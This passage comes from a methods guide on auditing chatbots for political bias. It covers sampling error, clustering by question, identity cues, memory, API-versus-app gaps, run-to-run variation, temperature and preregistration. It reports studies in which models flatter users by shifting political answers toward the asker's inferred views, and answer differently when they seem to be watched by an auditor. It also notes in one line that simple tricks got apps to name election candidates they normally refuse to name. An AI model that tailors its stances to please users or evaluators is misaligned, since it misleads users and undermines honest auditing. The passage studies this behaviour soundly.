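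All of this assumes that the questions are a random sample, and the Post's were not. The interval accounts for chance in which questions are drawn from a list, but not for the choice of list. When the critic dropped the fringe questions, GPT-5.5's share fell by more than half. No interval would have predicted that drop, because removing those questions changed the population being sampled.

Adding questions narrows the range slowly. For a share near 50%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 100 questions, and a margin of 5 requires nearly 400. IssueBench's result of 17 out of 20 gives a range of about 64% to 95%, and using more templates for each issue would not narrow it.

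### Ten wordings are not ten questions

An auditor with 30 questions might write ten versions of each and collect 300 answers. Using 300 instead of 30 in the formula would give a range of about 75% to 84% for a share of 80%. This range is far too narrow, because a model that opposes the death penalty in one wording will probably oppose it in the other nine. The extra answers show how the model handles these 30 questions, but give little information about others.

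Suppose the model gives left-only answers to all ten versions of 21 questions, to five versions of six questions, and to none for the remaining three. The overall share is 80%. To get an honest margin of error, the auditor first calculates the share for each question and then treats those 30 shares as the data:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_q (y_q - \bar{y})^2}{Q(Q-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{21(0.2)^2 + 6(0.3)^2 + 3(0.8)^2}{30 \times 29}} = 0.062$$

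*Q* is the number of questions, *y<sub>q</sub>* is the share for one question and *ȳ* is the average share. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error (*SE*), or 12 percentage points, so the range is 68% to 92%. Statisticians call this method clustering the errors by question. When questions have different numbers of answers, the auditor can do it with statistical software or use the bootstrap described earlier, drawing whole questions with all their wordings and runs.

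Another formula shows how little the extra wordings add. With *m* wordings per question and a correlation of *ρ* between answers to the same question, the answers are worth

$$n_{effective} = \frac{Qm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. In this example *ρ* is about 0.66, so the 300 answers are worth about 43 questions. With a thousand wordings of each question, the auditor would have 30,000 answers, worth about 45.

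If the auditor can collect only 300 answers, asking 300 different questions once each, with the wordings assigned at random, would reduce the margin from 12 points to about 4.5. But with only one wording per question, the auditor couldn't tell whether a surprising answer came from the question or from its phrasing. A reasonable compromise is to use two or three wordings per question, including one that reverses the question's direction, and to ask as many questions as the 300 answers allow.

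## Does the answer depend on who asks, and where?

An auditor can vary a question's wording, direction and task without accounting for who is asking. Most audits send prompts through the API and tell the model nothing about the user. Real users usually reach a chatbot through an app, and they may have told it about their job, family and politics. If the model adapts to its user, or the app behaves differently from the API, the audit's result may not apply to these users.

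### One added sentence can reverse the result

Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam tested whether models' answers depend on who asks in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026 they gave six models three questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a long-running survey. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

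They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 panel questions that divided the parties most, adding a sentence about the asker. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another said "progressive Democrat" instead. The questions and answer options stayed the same. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

For the panel questions, Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far each answer was from those of Democrats and Republicans. If a question has *K* evenly spaced options in order, the distance is:

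$$D = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left|F_{model}(k) - F_{party}(k)\right|$$

Here *F(k)* is the share of answers at option *k* or earlier. Suppose a model picks the first of four options. Democrats split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% across the options in order, and Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The model's distance is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.23, from Democrats and (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.67, from Republicans. Its answer therefore counts as closer to Democrats.

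Without any cue, all six models were left of centre on all three questionnaires. On the 500 most divisive panel questions, the results were:

| What the model knew about the asker | Answers closer to Democrats (range across models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points and put all six models closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. On the Political Compass, every model except GPT-4o crossed from left to right. The progressive cue had a much smaller effect.

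When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the results stayed within five points of those with no cue. The models may have answered the prompts with no cue as if an auditor were asking.

### Were the models trying to please the auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel think that a model guesses who is asking and shifts its answers towards what that person wants to hear. In their view, a plain survey question already suggests a left-leaning asker, so telling the model that the asker is progressive changes little.

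To test this, they had the models name the option the asker wanted to hear before answering. On the 30 most partisan questions, with no information about the asker, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican answer 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time with the progressive cue and 19% with the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

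But the models also rated this imagined asker's ideology at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is almost exactly the centre, which fits poorly with the idea of a left-leaning asker. A model might instead treat the Democratic option as correct and assume that a researcher wants correct answers. Törnberg and Schimmel also warn that models' reports about themselves may not match what drives their answers.

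The weak effect of the progressive cue could be a ceiling effect. A model that is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can rise by only 25 percentage points but can fall by 75. The published ranges imply that the progressive cue moved each model roughly 40–70% of the way to its limit, and the conservative cue roughly 40–80%. By this measure, the two cues are similar in strength.

The paper's headline figure, that rightward shifts were eight times as large as leftward ones, is also fragile because it is a ratio of average shifts, and the average leftward shift was only 0.010. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the leftward shift was zero, so the ratio was no longer meaningful.

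They accept that a ceiling effect fits their data, but they reject the explanation that training has made models resist conservative cues, because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). With only six models, though, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about zero to 0.98. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because if all six models had ended up in the same place, those that started furthest left would have had to move furthest. A ceiling effect can explain why one cue had more effect than the other, but not why the conservative cue reversed the results.

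The models may have taken that cue as an instruction, treating "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the prompt gave no cue, and they point again to the correlation. But the 75% figure doesn't show how the models interpreted the conservative prompt, and Törnberg and Schimmel concede that instruction-following almost certainly played some part.

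A milder cue in the same experiment is better evidence for their view, because the asker didn't ask for anyone's opinion. When the asker claimed only to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the answers still moved right, though by less.

Timoneda removed the ambiguity more thoroughly. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Finally they had the system guess their ideology, which shows whether it had picked up the hints. The results varied by system and topic:

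- On abortion, GPT shifted towards every user's side and Grok only towards conservatives'. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else. Gemma, from Google, refused everyone.
- On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user much the same answer.
- On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, all six agreed with the user.

Models adapt to users without an instruction, but less uniformly than the questionnaires suggest. How much they adapt also depends on the kind of hint. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested 13 models with a label describing the user, with an opinion from the user, and with both. A model that responded strongly to labels didn't necessarily respond strongly to opinions, and the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects. An auditor who tests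 only party labels could therefore miss a model that shifts its answers toward the user's stated opinions.

### Is there a neutral asker?

Törnberg and Schimmel concede that they have no neutral baseline, because any prompt's wording may suggest a certain kind of person. They describe the left lean under ordinary audit prompts as real, and they don't claim that it would disappear under a truly neutral prompt.

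They did test three askers with no stated politics: an "ordinary American" answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, and a retiree who got a survey in the mail. On the 30 most partisan questions, these changed the models' average distance from Democrats by +0.035, −0.008 and +0.032, respectively. The conservative cue changed it by +0.47.

A retiree got nearly the same answers, which weakens the idea that the lean is mostly deference to an academic. It doesn't refute the idea, because two of the three sentences still mentioned a survey and all the questions were still multiple choice. An auditor can safely say that these models lean left when a stranger gives them a questionnaire, and that the lean can reverse when the stranger claims to be a conservative Republican. The comparison uses Pew respondents from 2017 to 2021, whose answers may not match what the parties' supporters think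 now.

### What ChatGPT's memory changes

Few people state their party before asking a chatbot about tariffs, but ChatGPT can infer it from earlier conversations because its memory feature stores information about users for later use. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without the user asking, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

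*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) planted political statements in ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers matched the politics the statements implied. Without planted statements, the answers were most like those given to left-leaning users. This shows that memory can affect answers when an auditor fills it with political statements, but real users' memories also contain non-political material, such as recipes, work problems and holiday plans.

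A Princeton University team measured the effect on real users just before the 2026 midterm elections. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent every question four times through each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

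Two model graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw the four answers together in random order and weren't told which were written using memory.

ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so a single answer with memory and a single one without would differ even if memory did nothing. The team therefore subtracted the ordinary variation:

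$$\text{Memory effect} = \text{average gap}_{\text{on vs off}} - \text{average gap}_{\text{same setting}}$$

Suppose one user's answers score +2 and +1 with memory on, and 0 and −1 with it off. The four on–off pairs differ by 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, an average of 2. The two answers within each setting differ by 1 point. Subtracting this from the on–off average gives a memory effect of 1 point. If memory made no difference, answers would differ as much within a setting as between settings on average, and the result would be close to zero.

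Across all users, the gap between answers with memory on and off was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the ordinary gap. This is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by a full point. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on. Both effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p < 0.05, respectively). The graders found only two candidate endorsements in ChatGPT's 576 answers to voting-advice questions, both with memory on.

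The team also says that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant", but a larger gap doesn't establish that. In one of its examples, the model's answer to a Republican in Ohio scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. Memory moved that answer towards the user's party and made it less slanted.

The post's diagram bases the ordinary gap on pairs of answers from the same setting, but its summary mentions only pairs without memory. The choice matters if memory makes answers more variable without moving them in either direction. A baseline taken only from answers without memory would then count the extra variation as an effect of memory.

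Blinding the graders may not have worked perfectly, because a personalised answer can mention something about the user. Tameez (2026), writing in Nieman Lab, quotes the team's finding that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The subtraction measures only personalisation that comes from memory. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access a user's name, approximate location and usage data. Any effect of these is present in all four answers, so it cancels out.

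These results are preliminary, and the team expects the numbers to change as it refines its methods and data. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost on 18 November, repeats the same figures and warning. MIT researchers are also studying how election answers vary by user. They said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

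Memory's effect in Princeton's audit seems tiny compared with the reversal that Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the two studies tested very different conditions. Törnberg and Schimmel told the model the asker's party, asked for its opinions and made it choose between fixed options. The Princeton users mostly asked for information, in free text, and ChatGPT had to infer their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel's result shows how far a model's answers can shift under strong prompting, while Princeton's is closer to ordinary use.

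### Do API results apply to the app?

Chatbot apps add system prompts, search tools and filters that a plain API call lacks. A test of voting recommendations in October 2026 showed how much this can matter. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the API to ask GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each. It instructed the models to give one name and not to hedge.

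Among answers that picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. When refusals are included, the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) show that GPT recommended a Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,437 answers, or 75%, and Grok recommended a Republican in 952, or 66%.

The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. OpenAI's spokesperson said the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). Parikh replied that simple tricks had got the apps to name candidates too, and that these largely matched the API's choices. Both can be right, because the models may have a consistent preference that the apps normally don't show users. The API result is therefore evidence about the models but a poor guide to what a voter sees.

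The API's settings also matter. In a follow-up, Convovo turned search off and asked the question both in its original form and with the candidates' names and parties listed. 林 reports that with the names listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. This version differs from the main test in both the missing search and the added names, so these counts alone don't show which caused the refusals.

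Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran a much more controlled comparison. They sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the website, within seconds of each other, with memory and, where possible, search turned off. Across nine benchmarks, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and answered repeated prompts slightly more consistently.

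The models' ranking changed too. The average correlation between the API and website rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on one where all the scores were between 92% and 96%. Large differences between models therefore seem likely to carry over to the website, while near-ties may not.

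None of the nine benchmarks measured political stance. The closest was a test of sycophancy. The model reads two versions of a personal dispute with the blame reversed, and fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on this test on the website than through the API. If the same happened with politics, an API audit would underestimate how far the model on the website adapts its answers to its users.

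In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. GPT-4o responded badly almost twice as often through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 responded badly more often in the chat interface, by a smaller margin. Because the direction of the difference can change between models, an auditor can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

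Imitating the website through the API doesn't reliably work either. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to the API, its consistency became similar to the website's, but the average absolute gap between their scores barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings didn't close the gap. The companies may also run slightly different models on the website and the API, which outsiders can't check.

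### What can an auditor vary cheaply?

The asker's identity is the easiest thing to vary. With 30 questions and four askers (one with no stated identity, a liberal, a conservative and someone who mentions only a job), an auditor needs 120 prompts per model. The asker's politics should be given in a separate statement, such as "I've voted Republican all my life", so that the model is less likely to treat the question as a request for a Republican's opinion. The asker who mentions only a job is a control that shows whether a nonpolitical personal detail also changes the answers.

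Checking the app takes more time but little money. The auditor can choose 30 prompts at random, paste each one into two new chats with memory off, and send it twice through the API on the same day. As in Princeton's subtraction, the auditor then takes the average gap between app and API answers and subtracts the average gap between two answers from the same place. Wang and colleagues mention that a platform's terms may restrict automated use of its website, a problem that pasting by hand avoids.

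Each design supports a different claim:

| Design | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|
| API, no information about the user | "Through the API, with these prompts, the model gave one-sided answers to 40% of our questions." |
| API, with the asker's stated politics varied | "The model's answers moved right when the asker claimed to be a conservative." |
| API, with politics revealed in small talk | "The model adapts to users who never asked it to." |
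| App, new account, memory off | "A new user who asked these questions that week would probably have seen similar answers." |
| App, with planted memories | "Memory can change the app's political answers." |
| Real users' accounts, memory on and off | "For these users, memory moved answers by this much." |

Only the last design measures how memory affects the answers real users get, and it needs volunteers, ethical approval and protection for private data. Its results describe people willing to install a research extension, who may not be typical users. An auditor who can run only the first design can still publish a sound result, but the headline should name the model and the API, not "ChatGPT".

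## How much do answers change from run to run?

The Princeton team had to subtract ChatGPT's ordinary variation between answers, and every auditor has the same problem. A model may give a one-sided answer on one run and a balanced one on the next, so an auditor who runs the prompt once records whichever came up. Running every prompt several times helps, but asking more questions usually does more to make the overall score reliable.

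### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects everything that follows, so two answers can begin with the same sentence and still receive different codes.

A setting called temperature controls how freely the software picks. If a token has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is:

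$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two candidates for the next token, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the more likely one has a 69% chance, and at 0.2 it has an 88% chance. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which in theory should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

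The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks first. The answer an auditor gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

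When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change slowed the software, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same explanation, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the problem as current.

A model's answers can also change with the hardware it runs on. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations. For the two models that don't reason first, it was under 2 points. Small differences have more chances to grow over a long chain of reasoning.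 Auditors who use a model through an API can't control the chip type, number of chips or batch size.

### Why not use temperature zero anyway?

A temperature of zero still removes much of the variation. But chatbot users normally get answers generated at a higher temperature, so an auditor who sets it to zero is measuring something that users don't see.

Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" to 30 questions, and at its normal temperature it gives the left-wing answer to each one 60% of the time. At temperature zero it would give the left-wing answer to all 30, so the audit would report 100% even though users get that answer 60% of the time. The effect on longer answers is harder to predict, because choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't necessarily produce the most likely overall answer.

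*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing a model's sampling temperature to reduce variation between runs. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from one-third to 1 across the questions, so the average score is 67%. Setting the temperature to zero turns every chance above one-half into a certainty and every chance below it into zero, which raises the average to 75%. It also exaggerates the differences between questions, which widens the margin of error.

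Keeping only the most frequent answer to each question, as Brookings did, causes a milder version of the same distortion. If a model gives a one-sided answer 60% of the time, a majority of three runs will be one-sided 65% of the time, and a majority of five runs 68%.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always distort results much. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the main part of their experiment at temperature zero, the gap between the effects of the conservative and progressive cues stayed within about 0.02 of the original for every model. The average gap was 0.16. A run at temperature zero is a reasonable extra check, but the main results should come from the service's normal setting.

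### More questions or more runs?

An average score is uncertain for two reasons. The auditor could have drawn different questions, and the model could have answered the same questions differently. Miller gives the variance of the average as the sum of the two. With *Q* questions and *R* runs of each:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{QR}$$

Here *σ<sub>b</sub>* is the standard deviation between questions, which measures how much the model's typical score differs from one question to another, and *σ<sub>w</sub>* is the standard deviation within questions, which measures how much its score on one question differs from run to run. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

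Suppose an auditor scores answers from −3 to +3, and the standard deviations are 0.8 between questions and 0.4 within them. For 30 questions run five times each, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{30} + \frac{0.4^2}{30 \times 5}} = \sqrt{0.0213 + 0.0011} = 0.150$$

| Design | Answers to collect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, one run | 30 | 0.163 |
| 30 questions, five runs | 150 | 0.150 |
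| 30 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.146 |
| 150 questions, one run | 150 | 0.073 |

Asking the same 30 questions five times each instead of once lowers the standard error by only 8%. The same 150 answers would lower it by more than half if each came from a different question. Asking 36 questions once each would be as precise as asking 30 questions five times each.

This doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. If the auditor can afford *N* answers in total, then *Q* = *N*/*R*, and the variance becomes:

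$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{R\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{N}$$

For a fixed number of answers, the run-to-run part of the variance is the same however the auditor divides the answers between questions and runs, but the part from differences between questions grows with every extra run per question. One run per question is the most precise design, as long as there are more questions to ask. This is true even if a model's answers are very erratic. In another of Miller's examples, the variance within questions is twice the variance between them. A second run of every question cuts the total variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it in half.

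*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions first, then on new wordings once the questions ran out. In a separate test of safety ratings, repeats accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average rating, while the choice of model grader mattered most. An auditor with money left over may therefore learn more by adding a second grading model than by repeating the run.

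An auditor can estimate the two standard deviations from a small pilot. Suppose the auditor runs each of 30 questions twice. For each question, half the squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance within that question. If these estimates average 0.16, then *σ<sub>w</sub>* is 0.4. Suppose the variance of the 30 question averages is 0.72. Run-to-run variation contributes 0.16/2 of this, and subtracting it leaves 0.64, so *σ<sub>b</sub>* is 0.8.

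Multiple-choice audits may not need repeated runs. If the API returns the probability of each option, the auditor can calculate the average answer directly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* did this for the Political Compass Test. The test's scoring makes single runs unreliable when a model answers erratically. According to the paper's reconstruction of the scoring, a model that chose every answer at random would get economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the scale from −10 to +10, so a single run could easily make it look moderately left-wing or right-wing.

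### When are repeats worth paying for?

Sometimes the auditor wants to know only about the questions in the audit. For example, a newspaper might claim that one model gave more one-sided answers than another to the 30 questions it printed. The variance between questions then drops out of the formula, because the claim doesn't extend to other questions. With the standard deviations above, the standard error of the difference between two models is 0.10 with one run and 0.05 with five. A gap of 0.15 points could easily be chance with one run but probably not with five.

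Repeats can also help with broader comparisons between models. The same questions are often easy or hard for both models, so comparing their scores question by question removes much of that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the remaining variation usually comes more from the runs than from the questions. On a coding test of 164 problems, two models' scores had to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst treated them as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowered it to 2–4 points. However, the paper mostly used coding and maths tests. Political multiple-choice answers may vary less between runs, so repeating them would help less.

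Rare answers are another reason to repeat a prompt. If a model endorses a candidate in 5% of its answers to a question, an auditor who runs the question five times has only a 23% chance of seeing an endorsement. The chance rises to 64% with 20 runs and 95% with 59. Princeton's graders found two endorsements in 576 answers. At that rate, an auditor would need about 860 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

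An auditor can't measure instability without repeating questions. Running every question twice is enough to estimate how often answers change across the whole audit, but not to call the answer to any one question stable. Even five runs can miss an unstable answer, because a model that gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time will give the first one five times in a row about 5% of the time.

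### How much do political answers vary in practice?

Törnberg and Schimmel's main experiment ran each prompt once. To see how much answers varied between runs, they ran 500 survey questions three more times on six models at temperature 1, with no cue about the asker, with the progressive cue and with the conservative cue, for a total of 27,000 extra calls. They measured each answer's distance from the average Democrat on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of this distance over the four runs averaged 0.021, and the median was zero because the models usually chose the same option all four times. Answers varied most with the conservative cue (0.034) and least with the progressive cue (0.011).

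The main result barely changed, as the gap between the effects of the two cues moved by at most 0.023 for each model. The much smaller effect of the progressive cue changed by 0.010 and disappeared in the four-run average, and for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 it changed direction. Random variation between runs seems too small to explain the 0.010 change, because with about 3,000 answers per cue it should typically move the average by about 0.002 or less. Something else probably differed between the first run and the later ones, such as which answers the researchers could read or the service itself.

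Models also differ in how stable their answers are. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered survey questions as particular respondents, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha with the runs treated as coders, was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but for GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. Even so, when the researchers used single runs instead of each respondent's most frequent answer, all 24 of their comparisons between prompts kept the same direction on average.

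Stability can vary just as much between questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions three times for each of many invented people. Run-to-run changes made up 5.3% of the variance in answers about personal responsibility for the climate, but 35.5% for interest in politics. All three answers about interest in politics still matched for 88% of the invented people, because the model gave nearly everyone the same level of interest. When answers vary this little between people, high percent agreement between runs can mislead, just as it can between coders who put nearly every answer in one category.

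Both of these studies asked models to play a role, and most of the answers above were chosen from a list. Free-text answers from an app may vary more. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites an audit of three chatbots on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. In that audit, resending a prompt in a new chat changed the accuracy of the answer for up to 53% of prompts.

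### Runs on the same day can be too similar

Vasilyev's own study shows that an auditor who does all the runs in one sitting can miss some of the variation in answers. Five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 (harmful) to +5 (beneficial) through their ordinary chat interfaces, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Scores from two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini, and 0.55 for Mistral. The two runs gave an action opposite signs less than 1% of the time for the Claude models, but almost 4% of the time for Gemini.

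Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. News is unlikely to explain this, since the actions were months or years old. Vasilyev thinks the most likely cause is the order of the 40 actions, which changed each day but was the same for both runs on a given day. Repeating an identical prompt would have missed this source of variation.

The older Opus 5 also became noticeably more neutral on five of the seven days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. At its highest effort setting, it scored 14.3% of the actions as zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before the release. Vasilyev doesn't know why, and nothing in the interface revealed the change. An auditor who had run every prompt a hundred times on one of those days would have gotten a precise result that didn't reflect the model's usual behavior.

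This may help explain Anthropic's warning in *Measuring political bias in Claude* that results "may fluctuate somewhat beyond the reported confidence intervals" because every evaluation generates new answers. Ordinary randomness should rarely push results outside an interval calculated from the spread of scores across prompts, because that spread already includes it. An unannounced change to the service, or anything else that shifts many answers at once, could. Adding questions or runs on the same day doesn't reduce that kind of error, so an auditor who plans to repeat prompts should spread the runs over several days.

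### Reporting the average and the instability

Two models can have the same average score but differ in how much their answers change from run to run. Suppose one model always gives one-sided answers to 15 of 30 questions and never to the other 15, while another gives a one-sided answer to each question in half of its runs. Both score 50%, but only the first gives users the same kind of answer every time they ask a question.

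An auditor who has repeated the prompts can show this difference with a few extra figures. Suppose a model answers 30 questions five times each. It gives one-sided answers in all five runs of 18 questions and in none of the runs of six. On the other six questions, the number of one-sided answers is four, four, three, two, one and one. The auditor could report:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 105 of 150 (70%) |
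| Margin of error for these 30 questions | ±3.5 points |
| Margin of error for similar questions | ±15 points |
| Questions with the same code in all five runs | 24 of 30 |
| Chance that two runs of a question disagree | 9% |

The smaller margin covers only run-to-run variation, and the larger one also covers the choice of questions, assuming the auditor drew them at random. To get the last figure, the auditor compares every pair of runs of the same question. Five runs make ten pairs, of which four disagree if the runs split four to one, and six disagree if they split three to two. Here, 28 of 300 pairs disagree.

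The average over these 30 questions is stable enough to publish, but an answer to one of the six mixed questions isn't stable enough to quote as the model's position. A journalist who wants to quote one should add how often it came up, for example "in two of five runs". An average for a single question should also come with a breakdown of the answers. When Vasilyev pooled all the chatbots' scores for the expanded admission of migrants through parole and asylum, 54% were positive, 29% were negative and 17% were zero. An average would have made this look like mild approval.

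## What should be registered before the data are collected?

An auditor makes dozens of choices about questions, prompts, runs and coding rules, and could have defended a different option for most of them. An auditor who makes some of these choices after seeing answers can drift towards the main result they expected without meaning to cheat. Preregistration guards against this because the auditor publishes a time-stamped plan before collecting the data, and readers can compare that plan with what the auditor did.

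### Twenty-four headlines from one small audit

Suppose an auditor is testing one model and has four decisions left:

- Length: a 30-word limit, or none.
- System prompt: the Washington Post's other instructions, or none.
- Exclusions: keep every question, or only those that divide the parties.
- Scoring: the share of answers that give only the left's reasons, that share minus the right-only share, or the share that favours the left overall.

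That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, or 24, possible results from one audit, and they can differ greatly. For GPT-5.5, the left-only share was 80% in the Post's audit and 15.8% in the critic's replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. Those two audits covered only four of the eight combinations of length, system prompt and exclusion rule.

Suppose the model has no political lean, and each of the 24 analyses has a 5% chance of finding a "statistically significant" one anyway. If the analyses were independent, the auditor would have a 71% chance of getting at least one false positive (1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>). Many of the analyses reuse the same answers, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

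P-hacking is trying analyses until one is statistically significant, and HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) is presenting an unexpected result as a prediction. Neither requires bad intentions. An auditor will probably look for a mistake in the set-up after a strange result but not after an expected one.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of guessing close to a number one has just seen. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other settings. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

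### What do communication researchers do?

Dienlin, Johannes and colleagues (2021), in *An Agenda for Open Science in Communication*, asked their field to do seven things: publish materials, data and code; preregister studies and submit registered reports; run replications; collaborate; teach open-science skills; adopt shared transparency guidelines at journals; and reward researchers for these practices. They suspected that many published findings wouldn't hold up. Of nine replication attempts in one special issue, two reproduced all of the original findings, three reproduced some and four reproduced none.

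In a comparison of 993 psychology studies, the average effect was a correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others. Preregistration may have prevented a lot of exaggeration, although researchers who preregister may also study smaller effects.

Five years later, few communication researchers preregister. Kruijt, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Open Science Practices in Communication Research*, coded 491 empirical articles published in 2025 in 20 leading journals:

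| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Linked to a preregistration | 9.4% of articles |
| Linked to an analysis plan written in advance | 9.0% of articles |
| Shared at least some of the data | 21.2% of articles |
| Shared all of the analysis code | 15.7% of articles |
| Shared the material at least partly (codebooks, questionnaires and so on) | 60.1% of 931 materials |

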